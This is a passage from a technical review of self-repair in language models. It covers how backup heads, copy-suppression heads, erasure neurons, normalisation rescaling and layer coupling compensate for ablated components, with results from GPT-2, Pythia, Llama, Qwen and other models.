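Compensation also appears in more recent models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each one, reversing the signal of one or two neurons removed slightly more than half of the model's margin for the correct True/False verdict. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to it. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal and so push against it less when it weakens. The other 16 were relays, which weaken too, as ordinary dependence would predict. These proportions may not hold across each model, because the study chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood.

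*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found a similar effect in a hybrid vision model. The study compared ablations with random disturbances of the same size at the same place in the network. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on model size in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on the indirect-object task. Even the smallest preferred the right name 99% of the time. In each model, they zero-ablated the heads that contributed most to the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect. Then they measured how far the logit difference fell on 2,000 new sentences. The shares restored come from comparing that fall with the direct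 effect removed. The last column gives the smallest number of heads that together supplied 90% of the positive response from attention heads.

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored | Responding heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 |
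| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 |

The three smaller models overcorrected and ended with a slightly larger preference for the right name than before. The three larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. Ablating the same number of heads in each model gave a similar trend. With ten heads ablated, the smallest model recovered about 80% of the lost contribution and the largest about 29%, although the size of the loss differed between models.

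The 32% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found at a similar size, but the experiments are too different for the results to contradict each other. McGrath and colleagues removed a whole layer during factual recall and followed a single token's logit, while the Pythia experiment removed selected heads and compared two names. The decline with size is well supported for this task in the Pythia family, but the evidence is too limited to extend it to larger models in general. All the Pythia models saw the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training for their size, and the comparison includes only one trained model of each size.

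Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without deleting them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. In the 410-million-parameter model, a deliberately crude rounding of ten heads reduced their direct effect by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Compensation therefore does not require removing a component completely. When they removed half of the eligible heads at random, however, repair averaged around zero, perhaps because this also removed many of the heads that could have responded.

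Heads in the larger models still respond, even though recovery is weaker. When Gupta and colleagues held the 34 responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. Yet the changes in direct effect across all the surviving attention heads, excluding those that suppress the answer, added up to only 0.07. Some heads may help while others hinder, so that most of the response cancels out, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

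## How later components compensate

The answer's logit can stay high after an ablation even if no other component takes over the ablated one's function. The final normalisation can amplify what remains in the residual stream, and components that counteracted the ablated one can stop doing so. Backup heads can also compensate by attending more to the answer and copying it more strongly.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

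The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the divisor and scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all self-repair. But when they ablated a head, froze every later component and let only the divisor change, a significant part of the lost logit still came back.

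The effect is easiest to see for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP halves of a layer run side by side, so only the normalisation comes after such a head. Let $S$ be the divisor in the intact model (the $\sigma$ of the earlier formulas) and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. The stream loses the head's contribution, and the model then divides by $S'$ instead of $S$, so the new logit is

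$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right).$$

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the slightly magnified loss of the head's contribution.

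Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and ablation reduces that contribution to zero. Suppose also that the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair from the 2% change in scale is therefore 0.19, more than a third of the 0.5 lost.

In this example, the change in scale restores 2% of the remaining logit, so the amount restored hardly depends on how much the head contributed. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the same change would have restored 0.198, and the logit would have ended up higher than before the ablation. This could explain some of the overcorrection on individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda found a last-layer head in Pythia-160M for which zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting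 that token.

Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from a learned constant in LayerNorm), so it can't change their order. It only makes the model more confident in the ranking the ablation produced. If an ablation put "John" ahead of "Mary", rescaling would widen the gap between their logits.

The stream gets shorter for a geometric reason. If $h$ is the head's output and $R$ is the rest of the stream, the squared length is

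$$|R + h|^2 = |R|^2 + 2R\cdot h + |h|^2 .$$

Zeroing the head removes the last two terms. The middle term is positive when the head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. This is likely on tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer, because other components probably support it too. Resample ablation removes the same two terms but replaces the head's output with another, which restores some of the length.

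Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this account. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The LayerNorm divisor fell on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. The choice of ablation mattered less for one head in GPT-2 small, where all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

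### How much repair comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda estimated the normalisation's contribution to self-repair by subtracting the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair after each head's ablation. On the tokens where a head contributed most, the remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers.

The 30% figure for rescaling is rough. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the unlimited values were too extreme to average. The 30% average could therefore partly reflect a minority of tokens on which rescaling restored more than the head had contributed. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Their discussion describes it as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. Where repair is only partial,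 the share of repair would be larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a much lower figure, at most 4.5%. The experimenters disturbed the one or two neurons that carry most of a True/False verdict and recorded the divisor on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. For one strongly responding later unit per model, they calculated how much of the response the change in the divisor could explain. The share was at most 0.6% when they set the neurons to their values on a statement of the opposite kind, and it reached 4.5% only when they pushed the neurons four times as far. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling alone would have changed the unit's contribution in the opposite direction to the change observed. All three units also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it as the disturbance grew, which rescaling can't cause because it multiplies the contribution by a positive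 number.

The 4.5% and the 30% measure different things. In the worked example, rescaling restored 0.19 logits by amplifying every remaining contribution by 2%. A single later unit that contributed 0.1 would have gained only 0.002. Rescaling would therefore seem negligible in a study of that unit, even though it restored over a third of the drop in the final logit.

The interventions also affect the length of the residual stream vector differently. Deleting an output shortens it, whereas a swap substitutes an output that may be just as long, and an exaggerated swap adds a longer one. In the Qwen model, the strongest swap lengthened the stream so much on true statements that the normalisation multiplied everything by 0.89, weakening the remaining contributions instead of amplifying them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore presents its result as compatible with Rushing and Nanda's, and recommends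 freezing the divisor in any experiment that deletes a component.

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered afterwards. When LayerNorm could rescale freely, a randomly chosen backup head had a 94.1% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen non-backup head. When they fixed every LayerNorm divisor at its value from the intact run, the chance rose to 98.3%. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average change for the other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. Rescaling had made heads in general look more important after the ablation, which partly hid the heads that were really responding.

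Rescaling accounts for some of the logit recovered after a deletion, though nobody has measured its share precisely. It doesn't explain why particular heads and neurons respond much more than others. Researchers studying those responses can remove most of the rescaling effect by freezing the normalization divisor, or reduce it by avoiding zero ablation.

### Copy suppression

The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right name in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on ordinary text and found that its main job is copy suppression, which has three steps:

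1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. At the last word, head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against "love". Its logit falls, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token would be among the ten that 10.7 suppressed most if the head attended only to that token. For 95.7%, they calculated that the head would attend most to an earlier copy of a token if the residual stream predicted that token.

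To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of the output from each of those tokens that lowers the token's own logit. The reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions, averaged over an open-source imitation of GPT-2's training data. Few components of any language model have been explained this completely, though the explanation doesn't predict exactly how strongly the head will suppress a given token.

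Copy suppression produces self-repair without an additional mechanism. In the indirect-object task, the name movers write a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to "Mary" and subtracts part of what the name movers added. Ablating the name movers makes the prediction much weaker, so head 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses the name less. As a result, the logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed.

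McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of repair to the two negative heads, a figure they calculated by dividing the change in those heads' contributions by the total change across all later heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* swapped the names in the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and found that head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other later head in the circuit.

Released suppression can't fully explain what head 10.7 does. A head that stops suppressing "Mary" should contribute nothing to the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found that 10.7 began to raise it. Perhaps other components predict "John" more strongly once the name movers are gone, and 10.7 raises the difference by suppressing "John" instead.

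The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 lowers a token's logit, it leaves 11.10 less of a prediction to suppress. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction strong, so 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss to this route through 11.10. The swap experiments are consistent with this, because 11.10's response to the name movers nearly quadrupled when the experimenters also controlled 10.7's output. Both heads respond to the prediction currently in the residual stream, so the compensation doesn't require any information about whether the other head is working.

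These heads have a use in the intact model, so their part in self-repair may be a side effect. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to limit overconfidence or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, but they haven't established which. They also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and a weaker form in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

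### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They explain the principle with an early component P, whose direct effect on the answer's logit is $x$, and a later component N, which reads P's output and adds $-0.7x$. Together the two components contribute $0.3x$. When an experimenter zeroes P, N's contribution also goes to zero, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and self-repair is $x - 0.3x = 0.7x$.

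This is anti-erasure, the weakening of an erasing component after an ablation. It depends on a causal link from P to N. If a third component drove both, ablating P would leave N's $-0.7x$ in place, and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

Rushing and Nanda looked for erasing neurons by ablating a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the neurons that lowered it.

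A small number of neurons often account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Most of the top repairing neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models were erasing neurons. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron was an erasing neuron on average, so the others must mostly have repaired by adding support.

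But about 40% of the layer's neurons also changed their contributions slightly, some helping and some hurting, and most of these changes cancelled out. The few largest repairs can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's net repair. The neurons that matter most also vary with the text. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher could identify the few neurons that matter most for a single prediction, but no fixed group of neurons compensates for this head on all text.

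### Redirected attention in backup heads

Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less after the name movers are gone, whereas a backup head copies "Mary" more. The two kinds of head respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Type of head | When name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its logit | suppresses it less |
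| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its logit | copies it more |

A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from each earlier position. At the last word, the name movers add their output to the residual stream before later heads form their queries. In a backup head, this addition makes the query match the key at "Mary" less well, so the head attends less to "Mary" and copies less of it. Ablating the name movers removes the addition and improves the match.

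McDougall and colleagues found this pattern by multiplying the weights that determine what a name mover writes by the weights that later heads use to direct attention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also used weights to measure how well the output of heads 9.6 and 9.9 lines up with what each of ten later heads reads to form its queries, its keys and the values it copies. Alignment with the queries predicted how strongly the later heads responded to a swap, with a rank correlation of 0.82. For keys and values the correlations were about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few heads. This supports the idea that the name movers change where later heads attend, though the evidence comes from ten heads in one model.

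Backup heads already attend to the right name in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads gave it an average of 19% of their attention, compared with 3% for other heads. Head 10.6 gave it 29% but contributed only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation, its contribution tripled to 0.21.

The backup heads' response to ablation affects the model's answer. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held all eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they ablated the name movers alone.

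### What triggers the backup heads

Name movers push the output towards "Mary", so the strength of that signal would be the obvious trigger for a backup head. The backup head would attend to "Mary" less when the residual stream already predicted "Mary". Head 10.7 responds to the same prediction by attending to "Mary" more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7 into two parts. One part lay along the correct name's unembedding vector, the direction in which a component has to write to raise that name's logit. The other was perpendicular to that vector, so it had no direct effect on the logit. They removed one part or the other and passed the altered outputs only into the queries of later heads, freezing the normalisation so that a change in scale couldn't affect the result.

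Removing the part along the name's direction made little difference to what most backup heads contributed, so the information that keeps their contribution low must lie mainly in the perpendicular part. A separate breakdown of the heads' attention scores supported this. Even the negative heads depended only partly on the name's direction, although copy suppression is supposed to work by detecting the current prediction.

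No one has yet identified what the perpendicular part represents. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may include a signal that a task is complete. Their proposal belongs to a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer refines it. An earlier component would write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and also write a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablated that head, the completion signal would be missing, and a later head with the same ability would copy the name.

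Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads sometimes copy names on more general text even when every component is intact, so they have the ability. The backup heads also began copying names in the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, this removed the output of every layer in between, so it doesn't show which part of that output had stopped them from copying names.

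Adding a head's output back into its own input provides more direct evidence. For some heads, such as head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, this reduced the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added. Rushing and Nanda call these heads self-repressing. Self-repression would be expected if a head's output included a signal that its work was finished. However, other heads became stronger, and a head can weaken in response to its own output without any general signal for completed tasks. The idea of such a signal fits what researchers have seen of name movers, but it remains speculative.

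### Which mechanisms need a replacement

Rescaling and released suppression don't require any component to take over another's function. Rescaling multiplies contributions that were already there. In released suppression, an erasing neuron or a head such as 10.7 stops suppressing the answer, as in McGrath and colleagues' erasure circuit, and it could do so without being able to produce the answer itself. Redirected attention requires a replacement. A backup head has to attend to "Mary" and copy it, so it is much closer to the toy self-repair circuit, though most real backup heads already contribute a little before the ablation. Head 11.10 also takes over a function when it compensates for 10.7, but that function is suppression, so it lowers the answer's logit.

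In the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues found that the three name movers contributed 2.52 of the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. If the rest of the model had not responded, ablating them would have left about 0.05, but the actual result was 2.29. Rescaling alone would have had to multiply the remainder by more than 40 to produce this, whereas Rushing and Nanda saw the residual stream shrink by only about 5% when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

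The eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The other 133 heads, which include both negative name movers, went from −0.77 to 0.39, an increase of 1.16. Only about half of the recovery therefore came from the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. Released suppression could explain why the larger group's total became positive, because the negative heads had been outweighing the support from others in the group. That group may also include unidentified backup heads, so half is a rough lower estimate of the share of this recovery that depended on replacement.

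## Whether compensation is switched on by damage or present all along

The term "backup head" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. But compensation could also come from an interaction that is always active. A later component might counteract whatever an earlier one writes, in the intact model as much as in a damaged one. Removing the earlier component would leave the later one with nothing to counteract, so the later one's contribution to the answer would rise without anything switching on.

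An ordinary ablation can't show whether compensation is switched on by damage or present all along, because it gives only two measurements. Suppose a later component contributes −0.4 to the answer in the intact model and 0.1 after an ablation. It may have jumped from one value to the other, or it may have moved in step with the earlier component's signal. Experimenters can distinguish these by weakening the signal gradually. If damage switches the compensation on, the later component's contribution should stay the same until the signal falls below some level. If the coupling is fixed, the contribution should start changing with the first small reduction and change linearly with the signal.

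Gong and colleagues tested whether damage in general switches on the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If it did, removing any equally important group of heads should activate them. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the harm their removal caused. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after the removal. A randomly chosen backup head had only a 40% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with about 94% when they removed the real name movers. So the backup heads respond to the loss of a particular signal rather than to damage in general.

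Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers in stages. The backup heads responded more strongly as more name movers were removed, while the response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat. A fixed coupling would produce this pattern, but so would several backup heads that switch on at different points. With only three name movers, there are too few stages to tell these explanations apart.

### The dose axis

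In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu control how much of a signal they remove. Their models read a statement and answer True or False. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the average logit of the words for the correct answer minus the average for the wrong answer. One or two neurons carry about half of this score, and the researchers call them the core.

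Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to some value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it midway between its original value and its partner's, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. A dose of −1 gives it its partner's value, so it signals the wrong verdict. Doses below −1 make that wrong signal stronger.

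Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. The ablation injects a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces, instead of just removing the neuron's signal.

Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal, but the dose still varies between statements. If the neuron's average activation is 4.4, the dose for this statement is 0.2, so a fifth of the signal remains. For a pair on which the neuron's activations are 5.1 and 4.9, the same average gives a dose of −6, because the formula divides by a very small contrast. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the replacement activation. An activation from another true statement may be close to 6 and change almost nothing, while one from a false statement may be close to 2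 and reverse the signal.

Doses are similarly spread out in real data. Among the core neurons, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. In GPT-2 small, the median dose from mean-ablating name mover 9.6 or 9.9 was almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with 9.6 and 8% with 9.9. Ablating one head by one method therefore gives different prompts quite different doses.

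This could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, but testing it on ordinary text would require a suitable contrast for each prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* supports this idea with a proof that interaction effects in such experiments grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

### The affine law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units contribute. A unit here is a neuron, or a single direction in which an attention head or MLP layer writes. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the score for the correct verdict fell. Unlike a direct effect, this measure includes the unit's effects through later components, so it can also detect units far from the output.

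They found that the contribution $E$ of most units was close to

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The constant $\text{own}$ is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and the slope $\gamma$ is how much the core's signal adds or subtracts. In the intact model $\lambda$ is 1, so the contribution is $\text{own} + \gamma$. A relay has a positive slope. A counterweight has a negative slope, so it contributes less to the verdict when the core contributes more.

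Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B is a strong counterweight. On true statements, its fitted constant is about −1.78 and its slope about −1.16:

| Dose | State of the core's signal | Predicted contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | intact | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | halved | −2.36 |
| 0 | neutral | −1.78 |
| −0.5 | half reversed | −1.20 |
| −1 | fully reversed | −0.62 |

The measured contribution was −2.86 in the intact model and about −0.4 with the core reversed, so the line is a good approximation but not exact. Neutralising the core would raise the neuron's contribution by 1.16 and fully reversing it would raise it by 2.32, which an experimenter might report as self-repair. But the neuron pushes against the correct verdict at every dose in the table. About 40% of its opposition in the intact model is a response to the core's signal and disappears when that signal is removed.

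The erasing neuron that adds $-0.7x$ whenever an earlier component writes $x$ is the simplest case of such a law, with a constant of zero. A completely linear network would also follow the law exactly, although it cannot detect damage. So if the law holds, compensation does not require a mechanism that detects damage and responds to it.

### Testing the line

To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured again at 0.5 and −0.5. The last column below gives the share of variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted. A value of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than using each unit's average.

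| Model | Units tested | Counterweights | Relays | No reliable slope | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 |

Across the four models, 68 of the 81 units had a reliable slope, and the typical error on a new measurement was 9% of the unit's range. If a shared switch had turned these units on only when the core's signal was nearly gone, their contributions would have stayed flat between doses of 1 and 0.5, and the fitted lines would have predicted the new measurements badly.

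The test is less decisive about the exact shape of the response. The new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. A quadratic curve through the three original points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend slightly. The measurements are also averages over several hundred pairs of statements, which could change gradually even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Excluding this would require a test on single pairs.

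The models' weights provide separate evidence for a standing coupling. In each of the four models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's write direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment exists before any ablation. However, it predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so alignment alone can't establish the slope. The same compensation also appeared in the models' versions from before instruction tuning, so the coupling comes from pretraining.

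A straight line shows when a unit responds, but whether the unit can supply the answer depends on the line's constant, which is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral. About three fifths of the 52 counterweights had a negative constant, so they still opposed the correct verdict at that point, as the Qwen neuron did, and their apparent repair is weaker opposition. The rest had positive constants, so they support the verdict by themselves, but the core's signal holds that support back in the intact model.

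All this evidence comes from a single True/False task and a preselected group of units. The law also holds only within the range of activations that real statements produce. Outside that range, responses usually level off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond full reversal. Many ordinary ablations fall outside it, so the law doesn't describe everything that earlier studies reported as repair. The study also doesn't rule out a dormant backup, one with almost no coupling in the intact model that becomes active only after an ablation.

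### Backup heads at different doses

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the heads that gave rise to the idea of a backup. They used 300 pairs of indirect-object sentences with the two names swapped, and perturbed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small by graded amounts. Ten heads they examined in layers 10 and 11 could respond. Seven of them responded linearly to the perturbation, and all seven were counterweights.

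Head 10.7, which already works against the answer in the intact model, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The backup heads responded much less. Heads 11.2 and 10.2, which don't look much like name movers in the intact model, had slopes of −0.13 and −0.08. The three reachable backups that do resemble name movers had slopes of −0.018 (10.10), −0.012 (10.6) and −0.004 (10.1), and the last two were too small to distinguish from zero. The heads that look most like spare copies therefore showed the least sign of a standing coupling.

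These slopes are small, whereas Gong and colleagues saw the combined contribution of the eight backup heads roughly triple when they zero-ablated all three name movers. One possibility is that heads such as 10.6 stay inactive as long as any name mover is working. The dose experiment left the name mover 10.0 intact, so it wouldn't have activated such a head, which would be close to a true backup switched on by damage. But the experiments also differ in their interventions and in how they measure a head's contribution. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the comparison value another way, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Giving graded doses to all three name movers at once would be a better test.

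The third head whose response a straight line did not reliably fit, 11.10, had a curved response because much of the name movers' influence reaches it indirectly, through head 10.7. Without that explanation, the curve might suggest a switch. When the researchers also controlled 10.7, the share of variation explained by a straight line rose from 41% to 97%.

### Opposition between adjacent layers

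If layers are coupled all along, the coupling should be visible without any intervention. Patrawala and colleagues found such a coupling in five of seven model families, where adjacent layers opposed each other on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, and layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

They then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer, from none of it to twice the normal amount. The next layer opposed that output roughly in proportion to the amount it received. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often began to write in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the network. The intermediate steps show that this response is one end of a gradual relationship that also operates in the intact model. An experimenter who saw only the complete removal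 would call the response self-repair.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. When a model processes the last group of digits in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this idea directly. Their evidence that the correction is selective comes from a linear approximation of how the next layer responds to small changes. They examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. Along these directions, the next layer's responses clustered around two values, one that almost completely reversed the change and one that moderately reinforced it.

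In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) explain compensation with much less appeal to purpose. In most recent language models, each MLP neuron reads a value from the residual stream, multiplies it by a gate and writes the result in a fixed direction. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero when the gate closes, so a neuron that reads a value of 2 through a gate at −0.1 writes −0.2. If the neuron writes in roughly the direction it reads from, it subtracts a little of what it read.

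Many neurons meet these conditions. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token, and over half of the neurons in the relevant layers wrote roughly along the direction they read. The small subtractions add up to a general damping. On average, the next MLP layer subtracted 15% to 46% of a vector in the stream.

If the next layer were correcting its predecessor's mistakes, it would damp the predecessor's output more than unrelated vectors. In all ten models, it damped the predecessor's output from a different token slightly more than the output from the current token. The output from the different token also produced the two clusters of responses that Patrawala and colleagues had taken as a sign of selective correction.

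Dam and Gopalakrishnan then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02, compared with −0.17 after the same extra training with an unchanged gate function. Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly. Both altered models predicted text somewhat worse, but the comparison is good evidence that leaking gates cause the opposition in these models.

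Removing a layer's output also removes the next MLP layer's damping of it, so that MLP layer writes more in the missing direction than before. No component has to detect an error or take over a task. This effect's contribution to the recovery of an answer's logit is unknown, because the experiments measured whole vectors, and the MLP layers amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions instead of damping them.

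GPT-2 has backup heads, but its adjacent layers do not oppose each other overall. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that its MLP layers damp the previous layer's output, but that the next layer writes even more in the same direction for other reasons. Some passive release may therefore occur in GPT-2 too, but it couldn't explain why a backup head attends more to "Mary" after the name movers are removed.

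Opposition alone also can't identify a counterweight in an intact model, because it is too common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that thousands of components lower every token's logit in every context. A token that narrowly lost received the same balance of positive and negative contributions as one that was never in contention. A counterweight has to respond to a particular signal, and the slope in the dose experiments measures that response.

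Some of this opposition is specific and useful. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a head that suppresses the repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models wrongly preferred the repeated name, and the suppression was almost absent. At the end of training, replacing the head's output lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively. Giving the early models the mature head's parameters closed 35% to 68% of the gap to their final performance. The models learned this opposition because it improves their answers in normal use, so protection against damage isn't needed to explain it.

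### The iterative inference hypothesis

The dose experiments show how later parts of the model respond, but they don't explain why backup heads can do the name movers' job. The iterative inference hypothesis offers a reason. It holds that any head capable of a task performs it unless an earlier head has marked the task as complete. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, traces the hypothesis to work on residual networks from 2017 and 2018.

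On this account, a backup head is an ordinary head whose task is usually complete by the time it runs. It reads the same signals in every run, so it is always sensitive to them. Whether its response is gradual depends on the signal. A signal that only marked name-copying as done or not done would produce an on-or-off response, while one that grew with the amount of copying already completed would produce a more nearly linear one.

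Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text fits this account well, because heads that worked only as emergency spares would not be expected to do so. The self-repressing heads also fit, since each weakens in response to its own output. But the hypothesis does not clearly explain the heads that became stronger in response to their own output, or those that showed both responses.

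The backup heads also copied names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, so both kinds of head can respond to the same input. But this transplant amounts to another severe deletion, so it can't show how the backup heads behave as a signal changes gradually.

Some support comes from outside the study of self-repair. Models build up their predictions over many layers and remain fairly accurate without the last layer. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that passing the same hidden state through a range of layers more than once, without retraining the model, improved accuracy modestly but consistently on several benchmarks. This fits the view that layers refine a prediction, since another round of refinement should help a little. But it doesn't show that any head responds to a signal that a task is unfinished.

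*Is One Layer Enough?* also counts self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. This is reasonable because the hypothesis predicts self-repair, but fixed opposition and rescaling predict it too, so self-repair alone can't distinguish between the three explanations.

The main evidence against the hypothesis is that later heads mostly don't seem to take up the tasks of previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads. Rushing and Nanda's explanation is that some tasks are too basic or too complex to repeat across layers. This is plausible, but it limits the hypothesis to tasks that several heads at different depths can perform. Unless we can identify those tasks in advance, it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

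### Dependence in the undamaged model

A standing coupling weakens the comparison with spare parts, and with it one argument that compensation comes from separate modules with overlapping functions. A component that still opposes the answer after an ablation is not a spare copy of the one removed. The comparison is more plausible for backup heads such as 10.6, which can copy the name and for which the evidence of a standing coupling is weakest.

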